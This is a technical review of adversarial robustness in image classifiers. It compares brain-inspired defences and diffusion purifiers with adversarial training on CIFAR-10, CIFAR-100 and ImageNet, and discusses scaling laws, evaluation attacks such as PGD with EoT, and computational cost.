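Adversarial training is the baseline for brain-inspired defences, and none has yet clearly outperformed it under an attack designed for that defence. Some brain-inspired networks resist very small perturbations about as well as adversarially trained ones, and a few are more accurate on images with fog or low contrast. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the highest scores reported for brain-inspired defences come from systems that contain an adversarially trained network or from tests with signs of gradient masking.

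### The best scores from adversarial training

Researchers have raised these scores largely with bigger networks and far more training pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network, on 500 million pictures. It kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, above the previous record of 71.07%, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the team mixed each real picture with seven from a generative model.

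Accuracy under attack is much lower on harder datasets. *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness*, the 2025 journal paper on CARSO, gives the best results from adversarial training alone as 42.67% on CIFAR-100 and 31.30% on TinyImageNet-200. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the leading networks of 2024 reached roughly 60%. *MeanSparse* claims new records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from modifying networks after adversarial training.

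All these figures are upper bounds, but different attacks give similar results on adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy is only about one percentage point higher under PGD with 40 steps than under AutoAttack. For many brain-inspired defences, switching attacks has changed the measured accuracy by 20 points or more.

### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how much further adversarial training could go. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying quantity and quality, then fitted a formula to the results. For perfectly realistic synthetic pictures, it is

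L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E stays the same. B and E take different values for less realistic pictures.

The formula gives the best split of a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. With perfectly realistic pictures, the network size N should grow as the computation to the power 0.48, and the number of pictures D as the computation to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more computation, the network should therefore be about 9 times larger and train on about 11 times more pictures. Earlier record holders used networks that were too large for their data. Following the formula, the team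 trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59%, about one point better than an earlier network with 267 million weights that used the same training computation.

But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They approximate the number of operations needed for training as 7,822·N·D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. A network with 300 million weights and 500 million training pictures therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. The estimate for matching human performance is nearly a billion times as large, equivalent to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

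That is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks and one way of training them, so it is better evidence about current methods than about what is possible. A defence based on a different principle might follow a better curve. It could also be useful if it only matched current robustness but needed much less computation.

### What people see in the attacked pictures

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team labelled them, as did GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures. The three people labelled about 64% of the pictures correctly. If they had also correctly labelled all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

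The researchers concluded that attacks within 8/255 sometimes change what a picture shows. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four viewers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most viewers made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal.

Roughly 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred without an attack. The three people were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions of the same pictures, but they still got about 11% wrong. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise in any case.

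Bartoldson and colleagues note that the 90.46% figure does not show how well people would do if an attacker targeted them, because the attack targeted a network. The figure's agreement with the predicted plateau may also be partly luck, since the figure depends on which network the team attacked and on three colleagues' judgements.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures therefore do not explain why networks are less accurate than people, though they may help explain why nobody can score 100%.

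Stanislav Fort's argument in defence of "Ensemble everything everywhere" requires that attacks changed what people see in about a third of the CIFAR-100 test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found such changes in about 7% on CIFAR-10. They used a different data set and attacked a different network, but the true share would have to be several times larger than theirs for the original result to hold.

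### Brain-inspired defences on the same scale

The table gives the lowest robust accuracy reported for several defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks differ in size, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Defence | Clean | Robust | Attack that gave the lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| CARSO | 86.86% | 76.13% | AutoAttack for randomised defences |
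| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.81% | 70.59% | Transfer from an ordinary network |
| CNN-F with adversarial training | 80.3% | 48.7% | PGD on the first pass |
| Competition between sparse units | 80.06% | 39.53% | Transfer from a version with another decoder |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 88.9% | 10.9% | Two adaptive attacks |

Only CARSO scores higher than adversarial training, and its score depends on a combining rule that may have defeated the attack. Its reported lead on CIFAR-100 is even less plausible, at 24 points over the best adversarially trained network. Bartoldson and colleagues gained less than 3 points on CIFAR-10 from an enormous increase in computation. The oscillator network comes close to the record, but its tests showed signs of gradient masking, so a better attack would probably lower its score further.

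Mumuni and Mumuni observe that brain-inspired networks lag far behind conventional ones in overall accuracy, and attribute this to incomplete knowledge of the brain. The difference in resources probably matters too, since nobody has trained a brain-inspired defence on close to 500 million images.

Most of these systems would not qualify for RobustBench, the main public ranking, which accepts only networks that give attackers usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop. Its organisers explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They make an exception for defences with a mathematical guarantee. The noise in VOneNet and CARSO breaks the rule on randomness, and systems such as Predify would probably break the rule on loops. Their absence from the ranking leaves them without a common test, but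 it is not evidence that they failed.

### Four models under one attack

Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, gave four brain-inspired models such a test: the network with retinal sampling, CNN-F, VOneNet, and a network trained so that its responses resembled recordings from mouse V1. They compared each with an ordinary version of the same underlying network and with two adversarially trained versions, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. VOneNet classified ImageNet photographs and the other three classified CIFAR-10 pictures.

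The researchers attacked the models with AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, using budgets of 0.25, 1, 4 and 8 out of 255. They also followed Athalye and colleagues' advice on defeating masked gradients. Robust accuracy was at least 3% lower than the models' designers had reported, and the drop was especially large for CNN-F.

At the two smallest budgets, the brain-inspired models did about as well as the adversarially trained ones, and sometimes better. At 4/255 and 8/255, adversarial training was clearly better. The experiment can't be used to rank the four models against one another under attack, because they used different networks and VOneNet had a much harder task.

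Machiraju and colleagues then tested the same networks on 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. The table gives each model's average accuracy, with the models ordered by their gain over their ordinary versions.

| Model | Ordinary version | Adversarially trained at 4/255 | Adversarially trained at 8/255 | Brain-inspired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-F | 67.5% | 76.9% | 73.4% | 77.9% |
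| Retinal sampling | 66.9% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| VOneNet | 38.1% | 31.1% | 23.2% | 38.2% |
| Mouse V1 recordings | 72.3% | 80.0% | 74.8% | 70.6% |

CNN-F and retinal sampling gained 10.4 and 8.6 points over ordinary training, but were at most about one point better than adversarial training at 4/255. VOneNet gained almost nothing, and beat the adversarially trained versions only because adversarial training made that network worse on corrupted pictures. The network trained on mouse recordings did worse than its ordinary version. The abstract's general claim that brain-inspired models beat adversarially trained ones on common corruptions therefore does not hold for all four.

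The averages also combine very different results. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of CNN-F's network from 42.8% to 81.4% on images with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 59.9% to 47.4% on images with reduced contrast. CNN-F was more accurate than the ordinary version on both, scoring 56.7% with noise and 90.1% with reduced contrast.

Machiraju and colleagues looked for the reason by removing fine detail from the test pictures and then gradually restoring it. The adversarially trained networks did best when only coarse patterns remained, and the brain-inspired models gained most when medium-sized detail returned. They suggest that a mixture of coarse and medium detail helps with both small attacks and fog, while heavy reliance on coarse patterns makes a network vulnerable to fog. This explanation fits CNN-F well but VOneNet less well, because VOneNet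 was 30.4% accurate in fog, compared with 43.4% for its ordinary version.

Robustness to corruption is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker. Adversarial training against perturbations of 8/255 gave VOneNet's underlying network better protection against large attacks but lowered its average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 38.1% to 23.2%. An attacker searches for the weak points of one particular network, whereas a corruption such as fog is the same for every classifier. Front ends that imitate the retina and the thalamus, and matching the receptive fields of V1, have so far improved robustness only to corruption.

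### Defences that do extra work on each picture

Predify, analysis by synthesis and the predictive coding filter all run a search or repeated updates for each picture instead of a single pass. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined a broader class of defences that run an optimisation for each picture. They carefully attacked a representative range of recent designs.

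None of these defences was significantly more robust than a static defence, which uses a fixed network. Some weakened the network they were meant to protect and also slowed it down. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising, and they extended the existing checklist for evaluating defences with steps for testing it.

Extra processing can make a network less robust because the attacker can manipulate that processing too. For example, when CARSO used plain averaging, it was far less robust than the classifier inside it.

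### Diffusion purifiers and better attacks

A diffusion purifier's score can change a lot when researchers improve the attack. These purifiers add noise to an image and then remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. In its original tests, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reported that its purifier, DiffPure, beat earlier purifiers on CIFAR-10 by at least 11 points under an attack that combined BPDA with averaging over random draws.

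Attacking a diffusion purifier properly requires the gradient through every step, but storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, so researchers used approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim, 2023) reviewed these tests and recommended PGD with expectation over transformation (EoT), which succeeded more often than AutoAttack. Earlier tests had often used the standard version of AutoAttack, which is unsuitable for randomised defences.

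*ADBM* (2024) describes a stronger form of this test. The attacker stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed, which gives the full gradient with much less memory. The attack takes 200 PGD steps and averages 20 gradients at each step. Under this attack, DiffPure with 100 denoising steps kept 45.83% accuracy with one denoising method and 41.21% with another.

The table compares results for three purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The exact settings of the attacks differ between rows.

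| Purifier | AutoAttack | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.29% | 42.20% |
| Adversarially guided diffusion | 78.12% | 66.41% |
| AMRM-Pure, best version | 75.83% | 62.13% |

The middle row shows the CARSO paper's comparison, apparently with the purifier described in *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024). This purifier appeared to beat every adversarially trained network under AutoAttack, but under PGD with EoT it fell well below the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* also reports that, in general, purifiers do better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with EoT.

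*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far testing has improved. Its purifier resembles the filling-in defences. A network hides some patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the rest. Attacked pictures are harder to reconstruct, so the purifier changes the picture step by step to make reconstruction easier. The researchers tested it with 200 PGD steps and 20 exact gradients per step, and reported the low figure of 62.13% as well as the high one.

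However, they used AutoAttack to compare their purifier with adversarial training, which they considered fairer. Under AutoAttack, their best version beats an adversarially trained network of the same size by 75.83% to 63.35%. But AutoAttack is a much weaker test of the purifier than of the trained network. When each system is judged by its lowest reported accuracy, the purifier is slightly behind, at 62.13%. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where the purifier's accuracy falls from 40.13% to 29.91%, while the trained network's lowest is 35.65%. The trained network did have a million extra training images, which the purifier did not need.

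Even 62.13% may be too high. The purifier changes the picture by

xₛ = Clip( xₛ₋₁ − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(xₛ₋₁)), η )

where L_rec is the reconstruction loss, λ the step size and η a limit on the change. The exact gradient of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who relies on exact gradients learns nothing about how to redirect the purifier's change. BPDA would be a better basis for an attack.

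Testing against attacks this strong takes a lot of computation. An attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws runs the purifier 4,000 times for every picture, and each run may include dozens of denoising steps. Dou and colleagues, like several earlier groups, therefore used a random sample of 512 pictures. At an accuracy near 62%, a sample of this size has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between purifiers are not reliable.

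Purifiers may still have an advantage against attacks that a defence was not trained on. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared a purifier with a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the purifier kept 71.2% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 49.0%. The gap was wider at an ℓ2 budget of 1 (73.4% against 19.2%) and under an attack that slightly shifts parts of the picture (56.4% against 4.8%). The purifier's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures come from AutoAttack and are probably too high. But if its ℓ2 figure fell by 29 points, as DiffPure's ℓ∞ figure did, it would still be about 44%, more than twice the ResNet-50's score.

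### The cost of training and of each answer

Adversarial training requires a lot of computation once, while a purifier requires it every time someone uses it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Once trained, the network needs a single pass to classify a picture. A designer can also halve the network from its most efficient size with only about 10% more training computation.

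Dou and colleagues timed several purifiers on batches of 32 pictures. DiffPure took 12.4 seconds per batch on CIFAR-10 and 81.5 seconds on ImageNet, or about 2.5 seconds per ImageNet picture. The most robust version of AMRM-Pure took 29.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 62.5 seconds on ImageNet. Fine-tuning a purifier can also be slow. Lin and colleagues found that generating 1,000 pictures and fine-tuning a diffusion model on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for an older kind of generative model.

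Brain-inspired defences vary widely in how much computation they need. VOneNet trains on clean pictures and classifies each one in a single pass, so Machiraju and colleagues are right that such a model needs little computation, although it competes with adversarial training only when perturbations are small. Retinal sampling needs five passes, and Predify's standard tests used 15 rounds of updates. CARSO needs more computation in both training and use, since it trains a purifier in addition to adversarial training and then runs its classifier nine times for each picture.

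### Replacing adversarial training or adding to it

VOneNet, Predify, the oscillator network and "Ensemble everything everywhere" were attempts to get robustness without training on adversarial examples. They need to match an adversarially trained network of similar size, or come close with much less computation. CARSO, CNN-F on colour pictures, and the combination of noise and bilateral filters that ranked second on RobustBench add something to adversarial training. These should be compared with the same adversarially trained network without the addition.

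A defence that would be weak alone can still be worth adding to adversarial training. MeanSparse, for example, is a modest addition to a network that has already been adversarially trained. It suppresses small deviations of the network's features from their average values, which leaves an attacker less room to alter them. MeanSparse has no biological motivation, but it resembles the thresholds that some brain-inspired networks apply to weak responses. Lin and colleagues found that adding their purifier to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 made it more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images.

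A faulty attack is harder to notice when a defence is added to an adversarially trained network, because a high score already seems plausible. Most researchers will suspect the attack if an ordinary network with a new front end keeps 70% accuracy at 8/255, but a rise from 68% to 76% in an adversarially trained network looks like normal progress, although a faulty attack could produce it just as easily. A useful first check is to test the full system on the adversarial examples that fool the trained network alone and count how many it classifies correctly, which should be many if the addition works.
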